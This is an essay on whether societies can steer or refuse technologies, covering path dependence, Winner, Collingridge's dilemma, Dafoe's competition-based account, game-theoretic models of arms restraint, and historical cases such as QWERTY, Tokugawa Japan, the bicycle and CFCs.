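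By these figures, acting early is also cheaper. If a government wanted people to use B and acted before anyone had adopted A, it would have to compensate only the first 20 adopters, which would cost 63 in total. After that, B would be at least as good a choice without payment. If the government waited until 100 people had adopted A, it would have to compensate 54 people, which would cost about 435.

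The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply that someone will often see a chance to profit by acting early. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and raise the price later. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes harmless persistence, mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, and mistakes that people could have avoided or could still profitably correct. Liebowitz and Margolis think only mistakes of the third kind count against markets, and doubt these are common.

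Puffert answers that people seldom have much foresight about a new technology. They may adopt one technology because they wrongly expect it to stay ahead, and discover a rival's advantages too late. Liebowitz and Margolis would class this as an unforeseeable mistake rather than a market failure. For the autonomy argument, however, unforeseeable mistakes matter as much as avoidable ones, because a society that settles on a worse technology before anyone could know it was worse has not really chosen its course, even if every buyer acted rationally.

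### Keyboards, railways and electric cars

Economists have argued most about the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it became the standard by historical accident. Its designers had chosen the layout partly to stop an early typewriter's keys from jamming, a problem later machines did not have. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find trained typists, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David thought this was why typists had never switched to the layout August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s. He repeated a claim that retraining on it would pay for itself within ten days of starting.

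*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard layout. The main evidence for Dvorak's layout was a 1944 US Navy study, which recorded speed gains of up to 75%, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to serious flaws in it. A 1956 US government study found QWERTY at least as efficient, and the ergonomic research Liebowitz and Margolis cite gives Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2% to 6% at most.

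Liebowitz and Margolis have the better argument about the keyboards' merits, but Puffert notes that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. Although they said that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, they gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was taking over. QWERTY may well have won by accident, but if so, the accident has harmed typists very little.

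Puffert gives a stronger example, the width of railway tracks. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the first modern railways. Most engineers have since preferred a wider gauge. But a new line is worth more if trains from neighbouring lines can run on it, so companies copied the gauge of those lines, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's.

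Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that people often overstate this kind of dependence on early choices. Some argue, for example, that electric cars, wind power or solar power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. Dafoe thinks one path was usually much more practical than the others, so engineers would probably have ended up on it anyway. He notes that AI researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, long before computing became cheap enough to make the method useful.

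Dafoe offers these cases as judgements, without measurements. They are plausible where one technology costs far less or works far better than its rivals, as petrol cars did when batteries were heavy and weak. The choice of gauge made less difference to how well a railway ran, so early accidents could more easily determine which gauge was used. This suggests that such accidents matter most when the options are nearly equal, and a wrong choice therefore does the least harm. The exceptions are technologies that harm people other than their buyers. Prices don't include that harm, so the bargain that Liebowitz and Margolis expect may never happen.

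If Dafoe is right, societies are less constrained by their early choices than Arthur suggests. But that wouldn't give people more control, because relative costs and benefits would have led to much the same outcome whatever they had chosen at first.

### The technological imperative

Arthur's model treats a technology as a single thing that people adopt or reject, but most devices are useless without many others. Winner argues that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, and he calls the resulting pressure the technological imperative. He reasons that anyone who chooses a technology to achieve a result must also provide whatever it requires, and then whatever those things require.

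One of his examples is the heart transplant. He remarks that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons could perform the operation. A transplant requires a donor, drugs to prevent rejection, and a way to move the heart within hours, so hospitals had to set up registers and transport teams. Transplants also gave doctors a new reason to ask when a person is dead, because a heart is most useful for transplant if it is still beating. In 1968, the year after the first human heart transplant, a Harvard committee proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death.

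Winner adds that such requirements come to feel like moral duties. Once people depend on electricity for heat and light, anyone who opposes a new power station seems to be asking them to freeze. He thinks a society can end up making enormous investments that it never chose and might have wanted to avoid. But he also compares owning a technology with having a child, which commits parents to years of work they only partly foresaw, and few people would say that those parents had no choice.

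The imperative also leaves more choice than Winner's wording suggests. He says that people who rely on electrical appliances must build as many power stations as they need, but how many they need depends on other decisions. A city short of electricity has to respond somehow, but it can insulate its houses or charge more when demand is highest instead of building another station.

### Reverse adaptation

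People's aims stay the same in these examples, but Winner also describes cases in which people adjust their aims to suit the technical means available, which he calls reverse adaptation. One of his examples is American schools in the 1970s, which had begun to fit their idea of education to what a test could measure. Computers marked the College Board's entrance tests by reading pencilled squares, so the tests could cover only what a pupil could show by filling in squares. Many pupils spent much of their last year preparing for the tests, and their writing got worse. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned him that schools would not value writing unless the tests required it.

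The College Board later showed that people could change the means of testing when it added an essay, marked by human readers, to the SAT in 2005. But it dropped the essay in 2021, and in the meantime many schools had taught pupils to write the kind of essay that scored well.

Large organisations can also steer society towards goals that suit their own abilities. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to the planets, a new type of aircraft and colonies on asteroids. Winner observed that NASA always used the same basic argument, that the country should not break up such a capable team. But the government cut NASA's share of federal spending from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. The agency got its shuttle but ended up much smaller than its managers had wanted.

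Winner does not claim that all large systems behave like this. He mentions a possible test, working out how much of the federal budget goes to purposes society chose and how much to purposes that technical systems promoted for themselves. He did not carry it out, and it would be difficult because most programmes serve both kinds of purpose. His cases suggest that organisations try to shape the goals they serve and sometimes succeed.

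### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard to regulate a technology early, while it is still cheap and easy to change. At that stage, people do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the early ignorance is hard to avoid because many effects appear only after a technology is widely used.

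Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car thought the car's worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could have restricted cars easily because few people owned one, but they had no way of knowing that cars would lead to smog and suburbs without shops.

Winner thinks some of this ignorance is voluntary. Anyone could have predicted that more engines would make cities noisier, and a council could have set limits before the noise damaged people's hearing. He argues that Western societies have avoided asking about such effects because they expect new technology to bring unplanned benefits and accept unplanned harm in return. American children had watched television for almost thirty years before social scientists seriously studied its effects on them. People harmed by a technology also tend to organise only after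 the damage has begun, when they can seek compensation but can rarely prevent the harm. More research would therefore reduce the first half of the dilemma but not remove it.

Collingridge did not expect prediction to improve enough to rely on, so he recommended choosing technologies that people can correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and then undo it at little expense. Suppose a country thinks it will need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity. It could build one large station over ten years, or twenty small ones that take two years each. If demand stops growing after three years, planners who chose small stations can stop ordering them. Planners who chose the large one have a station that is about a third built and produces no electricity, and they may well finish it simply because they have started.

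This advice is attractive because it requires no forecast. Reversibility had let anaesthetists manage drugs they did not fully understand, and the advice makes it a rule for choosing what to build. Following the rule raises costs, because large plants often produce each unit more cheaply than small ones. Planners have to pay the extra cost every year as a kind of insurance, and in most years they will seem to have wasted the money.

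The advice works less well for slow harms such as those of asbestos, because people discover the mistake only after it has done irreversible damage. A more basic difficulty is that many small decisions can each be easy to correct while their combined result is not. A family can sell its car within a week, but it cannot bring back the shops and bus routes that disappeared as its neighbours bought cars. Cars would pass Collingridge's test because they are small units that people can buy or sell one at a time, yet few technologies have become harder to remove.

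In a model by the economist Robin Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, nobody knows at first which of two technologies is better, and each use of one provides information about it. Individual buyers have little reason to try the one that looks worse, but a government can pay for trials of it because everyone benefits from the results. Keeping a rival technology in use would also preserve the skills and suppliers that people would need to switch to it later. Such funding, combined with Collingridge's rule, resolves much of the dilemma for technologies whose harms appear within a few years. It helps less with slow harms, and it requires a government willing to spend money on something most buyers don't yet want.

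People also have to agree that something is a mistake. Car owners and residents who cannot sleep may judge the same road differently, and even a cheap correction will not happen if only the residents want it and they have no influence. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling therefore re-examine his work with accountability and public engagement in mind.

### Inertia and autonomy

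Hughes himself wrote in 1987 that large systems do not become autonomous, even after long growth, and that observers often mistake high momentum for autonomy. A loaded goods train, for example, needs a mile or more to stop because of its weight, but that weight doesn't explain where the train is going or show that the brakes have failed.

People have changed systems with a great deal of momentum. Over two days in 1886, railway companies in the American South moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track to match the gauge used in the North. In 1967, Sweden's government moved all traffic from the left to the right on a single morning, a change that individual drivers on Arthur's island could not make. In both cases some authority could set a date for everyone, and neighbouring places already used the new standard. Change is much harder when nobody has such authority, or when no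 replacement is ready.

Equipment can also outlast its original purpose without determining what it is used for next. In another of Hughes's cases, the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War to power factories that would make nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready. The dam's existence gave politicians a reason to find another use for it, but they argued for more than a decade about what that should be, and Henry Ford offered to take over the site. Congress settled the question in 1933 by making the dam part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that supplied electricity and controlled floods.

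Momentum therefore supports a limited version of the autonomy argument's fourth step. Past investment makes some choices expensive and gives those who made it a reason to resist change. It does not prevent a government or company from paying for the change, nor does it fully explain the direction a technology takes. IG Farben's spending on hydrogenation explains why the company wanted a contract in 1933, but the Nazi government signed it because it was preparing to rearm and Germany had very little oil.

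## How competition removes the option to refuse a technology

Rivalry between countries and between companies, like past investment, can keep institutions from steering technical development. Dafoe explains how in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), and calls his account military-economic adaptationism. Adaptationists in biology explain an animal's features by the advantage those features gave its ancestors. Dafoe similarly explains the survival of technologies and ways of life by the advantage they give in war and trade.

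### From an open door to a push

The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. Dafoe accepts this and replies, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that military and economic competition "forces us through". His account has four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group can use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or militarily stronger.
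3. The stronger group puts pressure on the others, for example by taking their customers or threatening their land.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose resources until they can no longer keep up their old way of life.

Suppose several villages fish the same bay under sail. One of them buys motor boats, reaches the fish first and sells more of them. It can then pay better wages, so the other villages start to lose their crews. People who prefer sailing can keep fishing that way only while they have savings or income from tourists.

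This result can occur even if nobody in the bay wants it. But the second step does not always happen. A town that bans leaf blowers loses nothing important to its neighbours, so the theory gives no reason to expect that the town will have to lift the ban.

### Levels of selection

Dafoe arranges the pressures on a way of life in levels. Psychology and local circumstances, at the bottom, largely determine what an engineer builds this week. Culture comes next, then economic and military competition. In his doctoral thesis, he put the natural environment at the top. A choice made at one level lasts only if it can survive the levels above it. For example, anyone can invent a new kind of art, but people who want to spread it everywhere will need money and may meet opposition. A group that beats all its rivals can still fail at the top level, as the village with motor boats would if it emptied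 the bay of fish.

The levels suggest that people are freer to refuse a technology where rivals are weak or distant, or where the technology makes little difference to wealth and power. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely doesn't choose its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal and that countries share more of a common culture than a century ago, which can weaken the pressure to compete. But he thinks the claim that a country is falling behind an adversary still strongly influences its domestic politics.

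He also argues that competition can shape behaviour in peacetime because people anticipate it. He compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test models in a wind tunnel that reproduces some of the conditions of flight, and discard bad designs early instead of waiting for aeroplanes to crash. The historian Walter Vincenti called this "vicarious selection", a term he took from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Generals do something similar in war games, as do managers when they work out how a competitor's new machine would affect their prices.

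This makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe concedes that an observer could equally attribute the same behaviour to a belief in capitalism or military greatness. People can also anticipate a threat that does not exist. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had very few, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of competition helped start the build-up, but no country had lost anything by having fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. To show that selection is at work, and not only belief in it, a historian has to find groups that held back and did lose.

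### Two rivals and one weapon

Two rivals can both adopt a technology that each wishes did not exist. Suppose two countries, North and South, can each build a new weapon. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

| | South refrains | South adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **North refrains** | North 8, South 8 | North 2, South 10 |
| **North adopts** | North 10, South 2 | North 4, South 4 |

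If South refrains from adopting the weapon, North gets 10 by adopting it and 8 by refraining. If South adopts it, North gets 4 by adopting and 2 by refraining. North therefore does better by adopting, whatever South does, and South is in the same position. Both adopt and get 4, although each would have got 8 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Understanding the weapon better would not help either government.

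The result does depend on the numbers and the rules, however, and people can change some of these. Suppose the countries agree to refrain and allow inspections. If inspectors catch North building the weapon before it is ready, South builds one too and both get 4. If *p* is the chance that they catch North in time, North can expect

10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 10 − 6*p*

from cheating. This is less than 8 whenever *p* is more than one in three, so even quite unreliable inspections can make the agreement worth keeping.

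Repeated dealings can have the same effect without inspectors, provided each country eventually finds out what the other did. Suppose they face this choice every year, and each will refrain until the other adopts, then adopt for good. If North adopts, it gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. If the chance of the contest continuing each year is one in three, it will last half a year more on average, so North's expected loss is 2, which equals its gain. If the chance is any higher, North does better to refrain.

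A less useful weapon is also easier to refuse. If adopting it alone brought 7 instead of 10, each country would refrain as long as it trusted the other to do so. If being the only one without it also brought 5 instead of 2, each would refrain even without trust. But if the weapon were decisive and adopting it alone brought 40, inspectors would need about an 89% chance of catching a cheat in time, and the chance of another round would have to be just as high. A country that expects its first success to end the contest has no later rounds to worry about, and some people in AI companies see their own race in roughly this way.

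Inspections and repetition make restraint possible but do not guarantee it, because North still does better to adopt if it expects South to cheat. Restraint also becomes harder with more rivals, since each has to trust all the others. Some people in a government may also gain from the weapon even if the country loses. Competition removes the option to refuse when rivals cannot observe each other, do not expect to meet again, or stand to gain too much by adopting first, but the table does not show that it always does so.

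### Japan and Perry's ships

Dafoe's example of a society that acted against competitive pressure is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 until 1868. Portuguese traders had brought matchlock muskets in 1543, and Japanese armies used copies of them in the civil wars that followed. According to Dafoe, the shoguns then gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. For about two centuries, nobody forced Japan to take it up again.

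In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open to trade. Two were steamships, which could move against the wind. Dafoe says that when the Japanese asked whether he would bring the ships again, Perry replied that he would bring more. He came back with a larger fleet early in 1854, and the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new Meiji government was sending people abroad to study Western industry.

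Historians of Japan reject the part of this story about guns, which goes back to Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians have found no basis for this in the archives. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households around Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warrior class had only 200. After the uprising of 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

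The shoguns did tightly limit the manufacture and possession of weapons, including guns, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), though gunsmiths continued to supply them. Villagers used their guns mainly to hunt and to protect crops from boar, deer and other animals. Villages also controlled who could have a gun. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his for another year, but the village refused because it thought he was selfish.

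Lords and villagers also generally avoided shooting at each other, even during protests. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Both sides feared punishment, and the lords needed the villagers to accept their rule. Repeated dealings made similar restraint possible between North and South, but in this case a central government could punish whoever broke it.

Japan therefore kept its guns but had little reason to improve them. Flintlocks, which replaced matchlocks in Europe, reached Japan by 1643 but remained gifts and curiosities. This partly supports Dafoe's theory, because military technology stagnated after the shoguns ended the wars between Japanese lords. Japan's history with guns is weaker evidence that a society deliberately gave up a weapon and later had to take it back. The shoguns' limits on foreign trade are a better example of a policy ended by outside force,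 since the shoguns had chosen those limits and Perry came to remove them.

Dafoe says he chose Japan because it is an unusually clear case. Elsewhere, he says, people often copy a richer or stronger society partly out of admiration, which is hard to separate from pressure. Wiblin points out that the sea had also protected Japan, while a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat much sooner. Japan shows that competition can end a society's freedom to go its own way, but a single case chosen for its clarity cannot show how often this happens.

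### Britain's national grid

Dafoe's other example concerns costs rather than a threat from foreign warships. He takes it from Thomas Hughes, who argued that Britain's many small electricity suppliers suited its tradition of local government. Just before the First World War, London alone had about 65 suppliers, using ten different frequencies. Munitions factories then needed much more power, and suppliers with incompatible equipment could not easily help each other.

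Dafoe says in the interview that the local systems lasted until the Second World War, but in his paper he gives the First, which fits the history better. Parliament passed a weak law in 1919 and did not create the Central Electricity Board until 1926, when British industry was worried about the price of electricity. The board had built most of the national grid by 1933.

Competition made isolated local systems too expensive to keep. The need for cheaper power was a strong reason to connect the power stations, but Parliament could still decide who should own them. The board owned the transmission lines, while councils and companies kept the stations and sold electricity to their customers until the government nationalised the industry in 1948. Supporters of local democracy therefore lost the isolated local systems but kept council ownership of power stations for fifteen years after the grid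 was built.

### Simultaneous invention

An inventor who keeps an invention secret may not stop competition from forcing it on people, because someone else may invent it too. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876.

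Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. Once people had boats and steam engines, someone was likely to put a steam engine in a boat, and it mattered little who did it first. Their list is good evidence that famous inventors are often replaceable. If Bell had gone into another trade, people would still have had telephones at about the same time.

The list proves less about inevitability. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that two inventions can share a name and still differ in important ways. A more basic problem is that a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out everything that only one person found, and everything that nobody found. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared inventors to people picking apples blindfold. If 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, then on average:

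| People who reach for the same apple | Number of apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two or more | 264 |

A list of only the apples that several people had reached for would have 264 entries and would seem to prove that every apple was bound to be picked, even though more than a third were still on the tree. Similarly, a long list of simultaneous inventions shows that many people were searching in the same places, not that every possible invention would have appeared.

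Most of Ogburn and Thomas's inventors also lived in Europe or North America and drew on much the same science, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an isolated society would invent. And invention does not guarantee use. People in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with working wheels, but they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and there is no sign that they used wheels for transport. Simultaneous invention supports the autonomy argument because it means a few inventors could not withhold a technology from everyone. People would still have to decide whether to fund, build and use it, and competition affects those decisions.

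### Close up and at a distance

Dafoe thinks scholars of the same history disagree about how much choice people had largely because some look more closely than others. Scholars who study a single workshop or committee, as the social constructivists do in their case studies, find people arguing over designs, while those who study centuries find trends that continued whatever particular people wanted, such as faster transport, taller buildings and greater use of energy. The historian Thomas Misa had drawn a similar contrast in 1988.

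Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the link between a study's scale and its conclusion is a robust empirical finding. However, the literature review behind his paper measured what scholars thought of determinism, not whether close-up studies find more choice. He reviewed 60 references, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on the history and social study of technology. Of the 25 verdicts he counted, 76% were critical, which supports his complaint that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's views. But journals from one field are a poor sample of what economists or political scientists think.

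He explains his view with an imaginary science of waves. One group of scientists studies the ripples made by wind, and another studies the waves made by rocks thrown into the water. A third researcher travels the world and reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when it is at the horizon. She cannot explain how the Moon could move the sea, and her colleagues, who can explain every ripple, wrongly dismiss her. Galileo really did mock the idea that the Moon caused the tides, and Newton's theory of gravity later explained how it could.

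The tide analogy shows that a pattern can be real before anyone knows its cause, and that people who study small events closely may miss the pattern. Wars are rare in any one place, so a historian who spends years on one factory may never see the threat that made its owner or government act. But scientists can measure tides every day in thousands of harbours, and they have only one world history to study. Unlike the sea, which cannot change the Moon's orbit, governments that understand why they are racing can also sometimes agree to stop.

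A historian who looks back over five centuries sees mainly the states and technologies that survived, and can easily assume that their survival was inevitable. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can fall into deterministic explanations without noticing, because their field has mostly avoided discussing determinism. Dafoe faces the same risk because his theory relies heavily on military history.

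The two kinds of study can also both be right, because they often answer different questions. Almost every industrial country built an electricity grid, which looks inevitable in a broad comparison, but a closer study shows that Parliament chose a public board with limited powers when it could have chosen private monopolies or full public ownership. Whether people had control depends partly on whether they cared about having a grid at all or about who ran it.

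### What selection keeps of Ellul

If Dafoe is right, an organisation can often refuse a technology on moral grounds, but it then loses money, territory or members to others that did not refuse. This fills a gap in Ellul's theory. Ellul said that moral objections cannot stop technique, but gave no adequate reason why an organisation that listened to them could not hold back. In his interview, Dafoe says Ellul saw people as choosing under pressure from the demands of technique. On Dafoe's account, the pressure comes from other people, and historians can look for it in particular cases.

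Competition also gives technical development a direction, which the stronger reading of the autonomy claim requires, but the direction differs from Ellul's. Competition favours whatever helps a group win, which may be a loyal population or a good harbour as well as an efficient machine. It can even favour waste, as when two armies spend fortunes on weapons that cancel each other out. Dafoe's theory risks the same circularity as Ellul's unless historians measure a technology's advantage separately from who survived, for example by comparing the range of two navies' guns before a battle.

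The theories also disagree about what would restore people's freedom to refuse a technology. Ellul expected technique to keep growing even without rivals, because each solution creates problems that require more technique. Dafoe's theory implies that people would have more choice if distance, a treaty or a common government weakened competition. Tokugawa Japan fits Dafoe's theory better, because the state stopped improving its guns after it ended the civil wars. Ellul could answer that Japan had not yet entered the technical age, and no modern society has been free of rivals for long enough to show which theory is right.

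Selection is therefore consistent with Ellul's observation that people often adopt technologies they would rather not have, but it explains the observation differently. It also makes the fourth step of the autonomy argument conditional. Institutions have little freedom to refuse a technology when it gives a large advantage and their rivals are strong and close, and much more freedom when these conditions don't hold.

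Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who murdered three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995, drew on Ellul's *The Technological Society* and also used an argument from competition. His 1995 manifesto repeats Ellul's claim that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) he argued that no society can rationally control its own development, because societies are too complex to predict, their members want different things, and even an all-powerful ruler would die and leave the plan to successors with other aims. He added that groups which sacrifice short-term power for long-term safety lose to groups that do not. These difficulties show that nobody can plan a whole society's future in detail, but control of development requires much less. People can reject one technology, or correct a policy when it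 fails, without predicting everything else. His argument also counts against the revolution he wanted, because if competition favours groups with more powerful technology, the groups that rebuilt their factories after an industrial collapse would defeat the ones that refused.

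## Cases in which societies redirected or refused a technology

Competition can leave a country little choice about whether to have an electricity grid, but the country may still be free to decide what kind. Social constructivists, whose best-known case is the bicycle, argue that social groups decide which form a technology takes through their choices and conflicts, and that an engineer's idea of the best design is one opinion among several.

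### How the bicycle got its shape

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) asked which groups cared about the bicycle and what problem each had with it. Most cyclists of the 1870s rode the "Ordinary", or high-wheeler. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. A 54-inch wheel covered about 14 feet. But the rider sat almost on top of the wheel, and a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars.

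The young men who rode high-wheelers for sport accepted the danger. Women were supposed to ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people opposed bicycles altogether. A clergyman who toured by bicycle complained that villagers threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels, especially just after school closed.

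Because these groups disagreed about what was wrong with the bicycle, makers tried many designs, including tricycles, modified high-wheelers and, from 1879, Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a lower front wheel and a chain-driven rear wheel. Some makers tried to end the argument by advertising. The makers of the Facile, a smaller high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still dangerous.

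Sporting cyclists and the public came to accept the air tyre because it was fast, although John Dunlop had introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. At first, most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at it, and sporting cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem. Opinion changed after someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle and it beat every rival. Race organisers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start. By 1898 everyone took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the safety bicycle's invention as a process that lasted 19 years.

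Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, summarize the general claim that technical facts always leave several designs possible, so the resulting design could have been different. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, argues that anyone who calls a technology the best should have to say whom it is best for.

Cyclists compared two tyres on the racetrack and adopted the faster one, which resembles Ellul's automatism. Pinch and Bijker reply that cyclists might have cared more about something other than speed, and that a racetrack is a poor imitation of a road. A later episode supports them. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the world record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, which the rider pedals lying back. The sport's governing body responded by barring recumbents from ordinary racing. Racing cyclists might all ride recumbents today if speed alone had decided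 the matter.

Still, mechanics had a good deal to do with the high-wheeler's defeat. With a chain drive that turns a 30-inch wheel 1.8 times for each turn of the pedals, a rider goes as far per turn as on a 54-inch wheel pedaled directly. Once makers could offer this, the big wheel lost its main advantage but was still dangerous. People could have settled on several kinds of bicycle, but it is hard to imagine most people choosing the high-wheeler.

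### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner answered the constructivists in 1993, in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. A black box is a device that people use without looking inside. He agreed that the constructivists had looked inside and learned how designs come about, but thought they had neglected what made the subject important.

Langdon Winner complained that social constructivists explain how a design won and then lose interest in what it did to people's lives. They also study the groups that took part in a dispute, so they miss people who had no say or whose concerns never came up. Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle did include women and people who threw stones at cyclists. But in the 1890s, agents of King Leopold's Congo Free State forced villagers to collect rubber, partly to meet cyclists' demand for air tyres. The air tyre affected no racing cyclist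 as much as it affected those villagers, who had no influence over it.

Winner's third complaint was that close studies of particular disputes miss deeper patterns, such as the distribution of wealth and power or the dynamics that Ellul described. He also objected that constructivists avoid judging whether an outcome was good. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* starts its own critique from Winner's, but argues that philosophers should pay more attention to empirical studies, especially constructivist ones.

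These criticisms are mostly about questions that constructivists had not asked but still could. Pinch and Bijker themselves wrote that the link between a design and the wider society remained to be studied. The bicycle's history shows that the requirements of existing technology need not determine a design, but it is not evidence about whether a society could have refused the bicycle, because none of the groups strong enough to stop it wanted to.

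### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that societies commonly refuse technologies and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable ones that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, the cloning and genetic modification of humans, and much medical research. She says the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

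The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers a narrower kind of case, in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The table compares five well-known cases of restraint, not all of which would meet that definition.

| Technology | Expected gain from going ahead | Could others see a breach? | Substitutes | Who decided |
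|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Sales in a modest market | Yes, by sampling the air | New refrigerants and propellants | Governments, by treaty |
| Supersonic airliners | Large in forecasts, poor in practice | Yes | Ordinary jets | The US Congress and regulators, then airlines |
| Editing or cloning human embryos | Small so far, perhaps large later | Not easily | Embryo screening, for most couples at risk | Legislatures and scientific bodies |
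| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year, and lives saved | Yes | Coal, gas, imports, later wind and solar | Voters and governments |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain for a country with nuclear weapons | Hardly | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Heads of government |

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production, and they later agreed to end almost all of it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements.

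The treaty also made staying out less attractive. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and a fund paid the costs of poorer countries that joined. Scientists were able to detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Ellul would have pointed out that some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments had to agree in 2016 to cut too. But in both agreements governments acted on the source of the harm, a kind of correction he thought the technical system lacked.

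The United States began developing a supersonic airliner in 1963 to compete with Britain and France. Its supporters expected to sell hundreds of aircraft. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom that is heard along the ground beneath its path. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over about six months, and 27% of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding the project in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land.

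Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, all with the two countries' own airlines. Congress had therefore refused a project that would probably have lost money, and Britain and France gained no advantage that could have forced the United States to follow. The ban was also based on how noisy aircraft were at the time. In June 2025, after an American company had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

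Countries have restricted work on human embryos more for moral reasons. Many banned reproductive cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Grace finds this case striking because countries have mostly held back without an agreement between them, even though she thinks the technology would make them more competitive.

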